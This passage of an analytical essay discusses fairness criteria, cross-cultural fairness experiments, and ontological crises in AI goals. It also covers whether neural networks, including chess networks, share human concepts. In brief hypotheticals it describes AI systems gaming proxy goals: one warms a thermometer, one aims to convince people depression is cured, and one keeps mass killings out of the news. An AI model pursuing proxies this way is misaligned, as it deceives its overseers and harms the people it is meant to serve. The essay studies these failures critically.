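Attempts to get around the impossibility theorems give this view some support. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to how a tool will classify them. Base rates can then change, so the criteria can all be met at once. But this works only if people in different groups get different rewards or penalties for the same classification, which gives them a new reason to complain.

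*Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang, 2023) instead proposes comparing matched pairs, people who differ in race but are otherwise similar. Matched groups should have similar base rates, which would remove the conflict. But we would have to decide which traits to match. If being poor is part of what it means to belong to a racial group in a particular society, matching people by income removes some of what we wanted to compare.

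We could also use "fairness" to mean only calibration and treat equal error rates as some other part of justice, as the chapter *Fairness* suggests. That would make fairness consistent, but the court would still have to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

The dispute seems best understood as a conflict between demands of fairness, although Hedden has shown that some of the proposed demands are weaker than they look. None of these readings implies that the concept of fairness will be dropped. People do not use "fair" to mean that every criterion holds at once, which would leave the concept empty. A tool that added two points to every Black defendant's score would be less fair than COMPAS, even if neither is perfectly fair.

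### How far people agree

If fairness is a single concept, people in different societies should have something in common when they apply it. Economists often study fairness with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported that average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. However, a player may make a generous offer only because she fears rejection, so offers are an imperfect guide to what people think is fair.

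A much larger experiment avoids this problem by asking people to divide money between others. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Participants decided whether to redistribute a bonus between two real workers, one of whom had either earned it by performing better or won it in a lottery. Across the world, the source of the inequality mattered much more than the cost of redistribution.

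People disagreed mainly about whether to accept inequality from luck. Meritocrats, who accept inequality from performance but not from luck, were most common in Western countries. Many people elsewhere were libertarians, who accept both kinds, or egalitarians, who accept neither. Most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, which reports the study's publication in September 2026.

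People within a country also disagree. In 2020 the same economists estimated that fewer than half of Americans and Norwegians were meritocrats. Americans' views about luck may also be inconsistent. NHH's *The talent paradox* (2026) describes a survey in which Americans accepted inequality caused by talent more readily than inequality caused by luck, even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about whether people control either.

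Children's objections to getting less than another child appear earlier, and in more societies, than their objections to getting more. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets, such as one for herself and four for the other child, or reject it so that neither got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven countries rejected divisions that gave them less. Older children also rejected divisions that gave them more, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda.

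A child who keeps the extra sweets may still know that the division is unfair. *Common and distinct equity preferences in children and adults* reports that when children and adults divided things between other people, equity norms explained both groups' choices. The groups differed mainly in how much they minded having more than someone else.

So people widely agree that an unequal division needs a justification, but disagree about what justifies one. The COMPAS dispute has the same form, since both sides want like cases treated alike but disagree about which cases are alike. The experiments don't establish why participants accept an unequal division, though. A participant who lets a lottery winner keep the money may think the workers were already treated alike because each had the same chance, rather than that luck justifies inequality.

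### Looking for a unifying theory

The concept of heat also split into two, temperature and quantity of heat, but physicists could explain both by the energy of molecules, so nobody had to choose between them. Chouldechova's equation relates the measures of fairness just as exactly, but it is only arithmetic. It would hold equally for a machine that sorted apples into ripe and unripe, and it does not explain why anyone should care about false positives.

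*Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) derives several of the criteria, including equalized odds, from one framework. The framework starts with a function that specifies how happy a decision makes someone, and different functions yield different criteria. This makes the criteria easier to compare, but people who disagreed about which criterion to use will now disagree about which function to use.

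An evolutionary theory might explain more. Nicolas Baumard and colleagues proposed in 2013 that a sense of fairness evolved because people could choose whom to cooperate with, and avoided partners who took too much. This could explain why people favour equal shares after equal work and unequal shares after unequal work. It less easily explains why some people let lottery winners keep their gains. Even if we could fully explain why people want both calibration and equal error rates, that explanation would not settle which one a court should give up.

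A moral theory could try to settle that. John Rawls proposed in 1971 that fair rules are those people would choose if they did not know what position they would occupy in society. Someone choosing this way could turn out to be a defendant of either race or the victim of a crime, so she would have to compare the harm of being jailed by mistake with the harm of being attacked by someone the court released. One theory would then cover both kinds of error, as the concept of energy allowed one theory to cover temperature and heat. But Rawls thought people would give priority to the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi, who had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, thought they would maximise average wellbeing. Physicists could test their theory of heat with a thermometer, but we have no comparable way to find out whether Rawls or Harsanyi was right.

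## Goals and human concepts in AI systems whose world models change

Suppose a programmer gives an AI system a model of the world as a collection of atoms. The programmer also gives it the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by how the atoms move. The system later adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal now refers to things missing from its model, so it can't work out which outcomes would achieve the goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

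A programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the system's sensor readings, since those stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc thought this unsatisfactory, because the readings are only a proxy for what the programmer wants. If the goal were a thermometer reading, the system could achieve it by warming the thermometer.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles to building a system that makes diamonds. The first is that we may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since there could be unknown particles beneath quarks. The second is that we may know exactly what diamonds are but not how to find them in the system's model. The history of science mostly helps with the first obstacle. Chemists could point to water even when they were wrong about what it was made of, but programmers can't simply look inside a learned model and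 see which part represents diamonds.

### From four cells to five

De Blanc proposed a way to translate a goal from an old model to a new one. He considered simple models with a finite list of states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. The method works like this:

1. Start with the agent's utility function, U, which gives each state of the old model a number for how desirable it is.
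2. Look for a map, φ, that translates each state of the new model into old states, with a probability for each.
3. Look for a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the symbol, it need not exactly undo φ.
4. Choose the two maps so that each model can simulate the other. For example, we can translate a new state into old ones, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations.
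5. Measure how far apart the predictions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and choose the maps that make the total as small as possible.
6. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it translates into, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, the new utility function is U∘φ, which means applying φ and then U.

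De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It believes that the corridor has four cells and then discovers that it has five. De Blanc ran a computer search for the maps ten times from random starting points. The best result gives these translations, with the utilities they imply for two possible goals:

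| New cell | Old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In de Blanc's example, the agent's goal was to stand at the right end of the corridor, and this goal carries over exactly. If the goal had been to stand in the third cell from the left, the agent would now go to the fourth. The third cell was next to the right end in the old corridor, but the fourth is in the new one, and the map gives full utility only to the cell next to the right end. This is correct if the programmer chose the third cell because she wanted the agent near the far wall. If she wanted it opposite a door three cells from the left, the agent will stop one cell past the door.

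De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said that it would take too much computation for large models. It also cannot show that a concept referred to nothing. The probabilities for each new state must add up to 1, so every new state has to correspond to some old state or mixture of old states. Because the new model must simulate the old one, any state that is possible in the old model also needs a counterpart in the new model. If the old model includes villages with a witch, where cows die more often, the method would have to count something in the new model as a witch. That might be a cattle disease, but it might also be an old woman who mutters.

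To reject any map that leaves too large a mismatch, we would have to decide how much is too much. Lewis left that question open when he said that a word refers to whatever fits its description nearly enough. A sensible limit might also allow maps that we should reject, since caloric theory fits modern physics fairly well.

### The same crisis in people

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, the computer scientist Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces the robot's model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function is written to take a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it crashes when it receives particles instead.

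Wei Dai thinks people face a similar problem. Our everyday model divides the world into ourselves, other people and inanimate matter, and treats someone's pain almost as a label attached to that person, but physics has no such labels. We avoid the robot's fate by keeping the everyday model and using physics only for particular calculations, so we never have to decide exactly which movements of particles are pain. Wei Dai doubts this would still work if there were huge numbers of copies of one person, or merged minds. There may be no principled way to translate our values into physics, in which case Wei Dai thinks nihilism might be a legitimate response.

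One commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few, because many translations would have the robot collect coins in its original house. The corridor example supports this, since both the third and the fourth cell are reasonable translations of the old third cell. But having many solutions is not very reassuring, because translations that match inside the old house may differ on everything outside it.

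Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, are more optimistic about changes in physics. They say that everything people value belongs to high-level models, which contain things such as tables and chairs, so we can keep our values when our knowledge of the low level changes radically. McCauley's distinction between levels leads to much the same conclusion. In a footnote, however, Demski and Garrabrant say they would also like to know what happens to values if the high level changes radically. The corridor is a small example of such a change, because both models describe it in terms of cells, and a better account of what is bad for people would be a much larger example.

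### Rescuing values

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that learning what something is made of should not, by default, change how much we value it. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He says they should recognise that they still have heat, "right there in the warm water", and learn to feel about moving particles as they used to feel about warmth, rather than despair that there is no real warmth in the universe.

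He offers this as advice, not as a prediction. Someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who transferred that care to particles. He argues that most people, while still confused, will find it more sensible to keep their values than to end up valuing nothing.

Some cases are harder. If people had valued both the heat of a fire and the heat of chili peppers, they would have to decide whether to value two different physical things or change how they felt about one of them. If they had believed that caloric made warmth good, they could go back to their original feeling about warmth and start again from there, instead of looking for the closest thing to caloric in modern physics, such as electricity. Yudkowsky gives the same advice to someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wanted and then stopped believing in God.

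The option of going back to an underlying goal is an advantage over de Blanc's method. A villager who wanted to get rid of witches to protect her cows can go back to wanting the cows to live, so she does not need to find the nearest thing to a witch.

It is hard to know how far back to look for factual mistakes behind a moral belief. Yudkowsky points out that the belief that God created all souls equal helped produce the movement against slavery. If we threw out every moral belief that has a factual mistake in its history, we might throw out equal rights too. He also gives the opposing argument that most moral theories people hold today are incoherent or evil, so a procedure that preserved them all would produce a mess. He does not settle the question, and my point about the villager does not help much either, because nobody disputes that she should care about her cows.

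### Wanting ghosts to be happy

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values depend on latent variables, things a model infers rather than observes. For example, we want other people to be happy and not just to look happy, even though we never observe their happiness directly. An AI system that tries to help us using our model of the world will repeat our mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things we value.

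Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. What should the system do if there are no ghosts?

In a 2021 follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski accepts the obvious reply that the AI need not do anything, then makes the example harder. Suppose people believe that they must keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and that this is why they should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep all these values without the old justification, drop every value that depended on ghosts, or try to work out which ones they would have held anyway.

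Someone could still object that people already have some tendency to react in one of these ways, so a good enough AI system could predict the reaction and act on it. Demski answers that people might not trust their own reaction and might want time and help to think first. A system that acted on its prediction would deprive them of that.

Demski's other example, depression, is closer to the concept of harm. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, although we talk about it as if it were a single hidden condition. An AI system might model each of these problems in detail without having a concept of depression. It could probably treat patients better than we can, but it would need some way to tell whether it had done what we asked. Demski warns against giving it the goal of convincing us that depression has been cured.

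He suggests that the system use models that, by our own standards, track what we care about. We can believe that someone else's model does this better than ours, as when a patient trusts an outstanding psychiatrist more than herself to judge how depressed she is. He also wants the system to recognise when no good translation exists, instead of using the least bad one.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when a translation between two agents' latent variables is guaranteed to exist. The theorem applies to agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables, provided each agent's variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common. The first agent's variable is then guaranteed to be derivable from the second's, whatever the second's is, only if the first agent's variable can also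 be derived from either part of the world alone.

Temperature meets this condition approximately. If a gas has settled in a container, we can estimate its temperature from a small portion on either the left or the right. Once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing more about one portion by studying the other. So any agent that can explain what the portions have in common must have the information we call temperature, even if it has no word for it.

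Wentworth and Lorell say that such variables do not always exist. Some parts of harm may come close, since a doctor can often recognise a serious burn from either the skin or the patient's behaviour. If a victim never discovers a betrayal, it is much harder to see how we could work out how bad it was from each of two separate parts of the world. The theorem also covers only things both agents predict equally well, and it guarantees that information will carry over but not that the other agent will care about it.

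### Do different models learn the same concepts?

Modern AI systems usually learn their models of the world from data, so researchers have to investigate what a system has learned. They could find evidence for any of three claims, which are easy to confuse: that the system can represent a human concept, that the concept stays useful to the system as it improves, and that the concept defines the system's own goals.

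Neural networks turn each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations in different networks become more alike as the networks grow, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, we might expect a future system to share many of our concepts even if nobody taught it to.

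In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of the evidence for the hypothesis came from the way researchers had measured similarity. Some common measures give higher scores to networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. That means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks, so larger networks have more chances to match by luck.

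To correct for this, they shuffled the data, for example by pairing one network's representation of a picture with another network's representation of the wrong caption. They repeated this many times to see what scores chance alone would produce, and counted only similarity above that level. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall structure of representations then disappeared.

However, networks still agreed about which items are near neighbours. If one network places a picture of a dog close to a picture of a wolf, another is likely to place their captions close together too. Chance has little effect on this measure, because with 1,001 items and ten neighbours for each, two unrelated networks of any size would share only 1 per cent of neighbours on average. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this agreement clearly increases with network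 size after the correction, but agreement about the distances between neighbours does not.

This is good evidence that different networks learn to group many of the same things together, but it is weaker evidence about values. Two networks could both treat a burn as more similar to a cut than to a birthday party, and still draw the boundary of harm in different places. To test this, researchers could give networks of different sizes descriptions of difficult cases, such as painless deaths and undiscovered betrayals. They could then check whether the larger networks match each other more closely than the smaller ones do in which cases they group with ordinary injuries.

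An agent also needs a model that predicts the results of its actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers had studied convergence mostly in models of images and language, and hardly at all in models of this kind.

### Human concepts in chess networks

Chess is convenient for studying whether human concepts stay useful, because players have named many concepts and some programs play far better than any human.

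Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's internal activity. In the early layers, their best probes were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent.

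They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in random positions along the back row. Accuracy for knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares, fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent. The network itself plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, so it may have learned familiar patterns of pieces more than general principles.

Lomasov and his co-authors conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. That conclusion goes too far, because they compared layers within one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. The last layers select a move, and they may no longer need information that earlier layers have already used. A simple probe can also miss a concept that the network has stored in a more complicated form.

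AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, provides some evidence against their conclusion. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for human strategic concepts in its later layers, using the same collection of chess positions. The test succeeded in 90 to 92 per cent of new cases, but it differed from the earlier test, so the figures are not directly comparable.

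The researchers also checked whether AlphaZero used these concepts, since a network can represent something without using it. When they slightly strengthened the activity for a concept, AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles that required it. So at least some human concepts were still useful to a superhuman player.

*Playing Dumb* (2026) describes a test of 172 human concepts in Maia-2, a network that can imitate chess players of different skill levels. The researchers examined positions in which it blundered at lower levels but not at higher ones. In 93.6 per cent of these positions, at least one of the concepts described something that the network handled correctly only at the higher level. With so many concepts, though, we would expect some of these matches by chance.

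### Concepts that grandmasters did not know

Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human experts lacked. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one noticeably stronger than the other, chose different moves.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a pattern of activity that distinguished them. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
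3. They used examples of each concept to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not know it, and kept the concept only if this helped on new examples. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from games between strong human players. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, then, only about 17 survived.

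Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on some of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, and the fourth solved just one more puzzle than before. The study also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second round.

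The concepts look more like an extension of human chess concepts than a replacement for them. AlphaZero seemed to combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways and give them different priorities. One concept involved provoking a small weakness in the opponent's pawns that would later make it worth giving up the queen. The grandmasters understood the idea when they saw it, and one called the provoking move "clever".

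But chess is an easy case, because the board, pieces and rules stay the same however well someone plays. AlphaZero could not discover that bishops do not exist. A system that learned about human beings might discover this about things we value.

### Representing harm and caring about it

AlphaZero also shows why evidence about a system's concepts is not evidence about its goals. Its final goal is to win the game. One concept that Schut and colleagues extracted from it involved gaining space by advancing the pawns that protect its own king. AlphaZero can represent the king's safety and still give up some of it when that helps it win.

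An AI system could treat harm in the same way. It might need an accurate concept of harm to predict what people will do, just as a blackmailer needs to know what his victim fears. This would be a reason to expect the concept to survive in the system's model as it improved, but no reason to expect the system to prevent harm. (Whether arguments about the origins of moral beliefs could change a system's values is a separate question.)

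It is also hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a system's goal is defined by harm or by the usual signs of harm. Wentworth imagines an AI system that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. They rank worlds with pictures of mass graves low, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system may then learn to keep mass killings out of the news. Its model could contain an accurate count of the dead without that count affecting what it tried to do.
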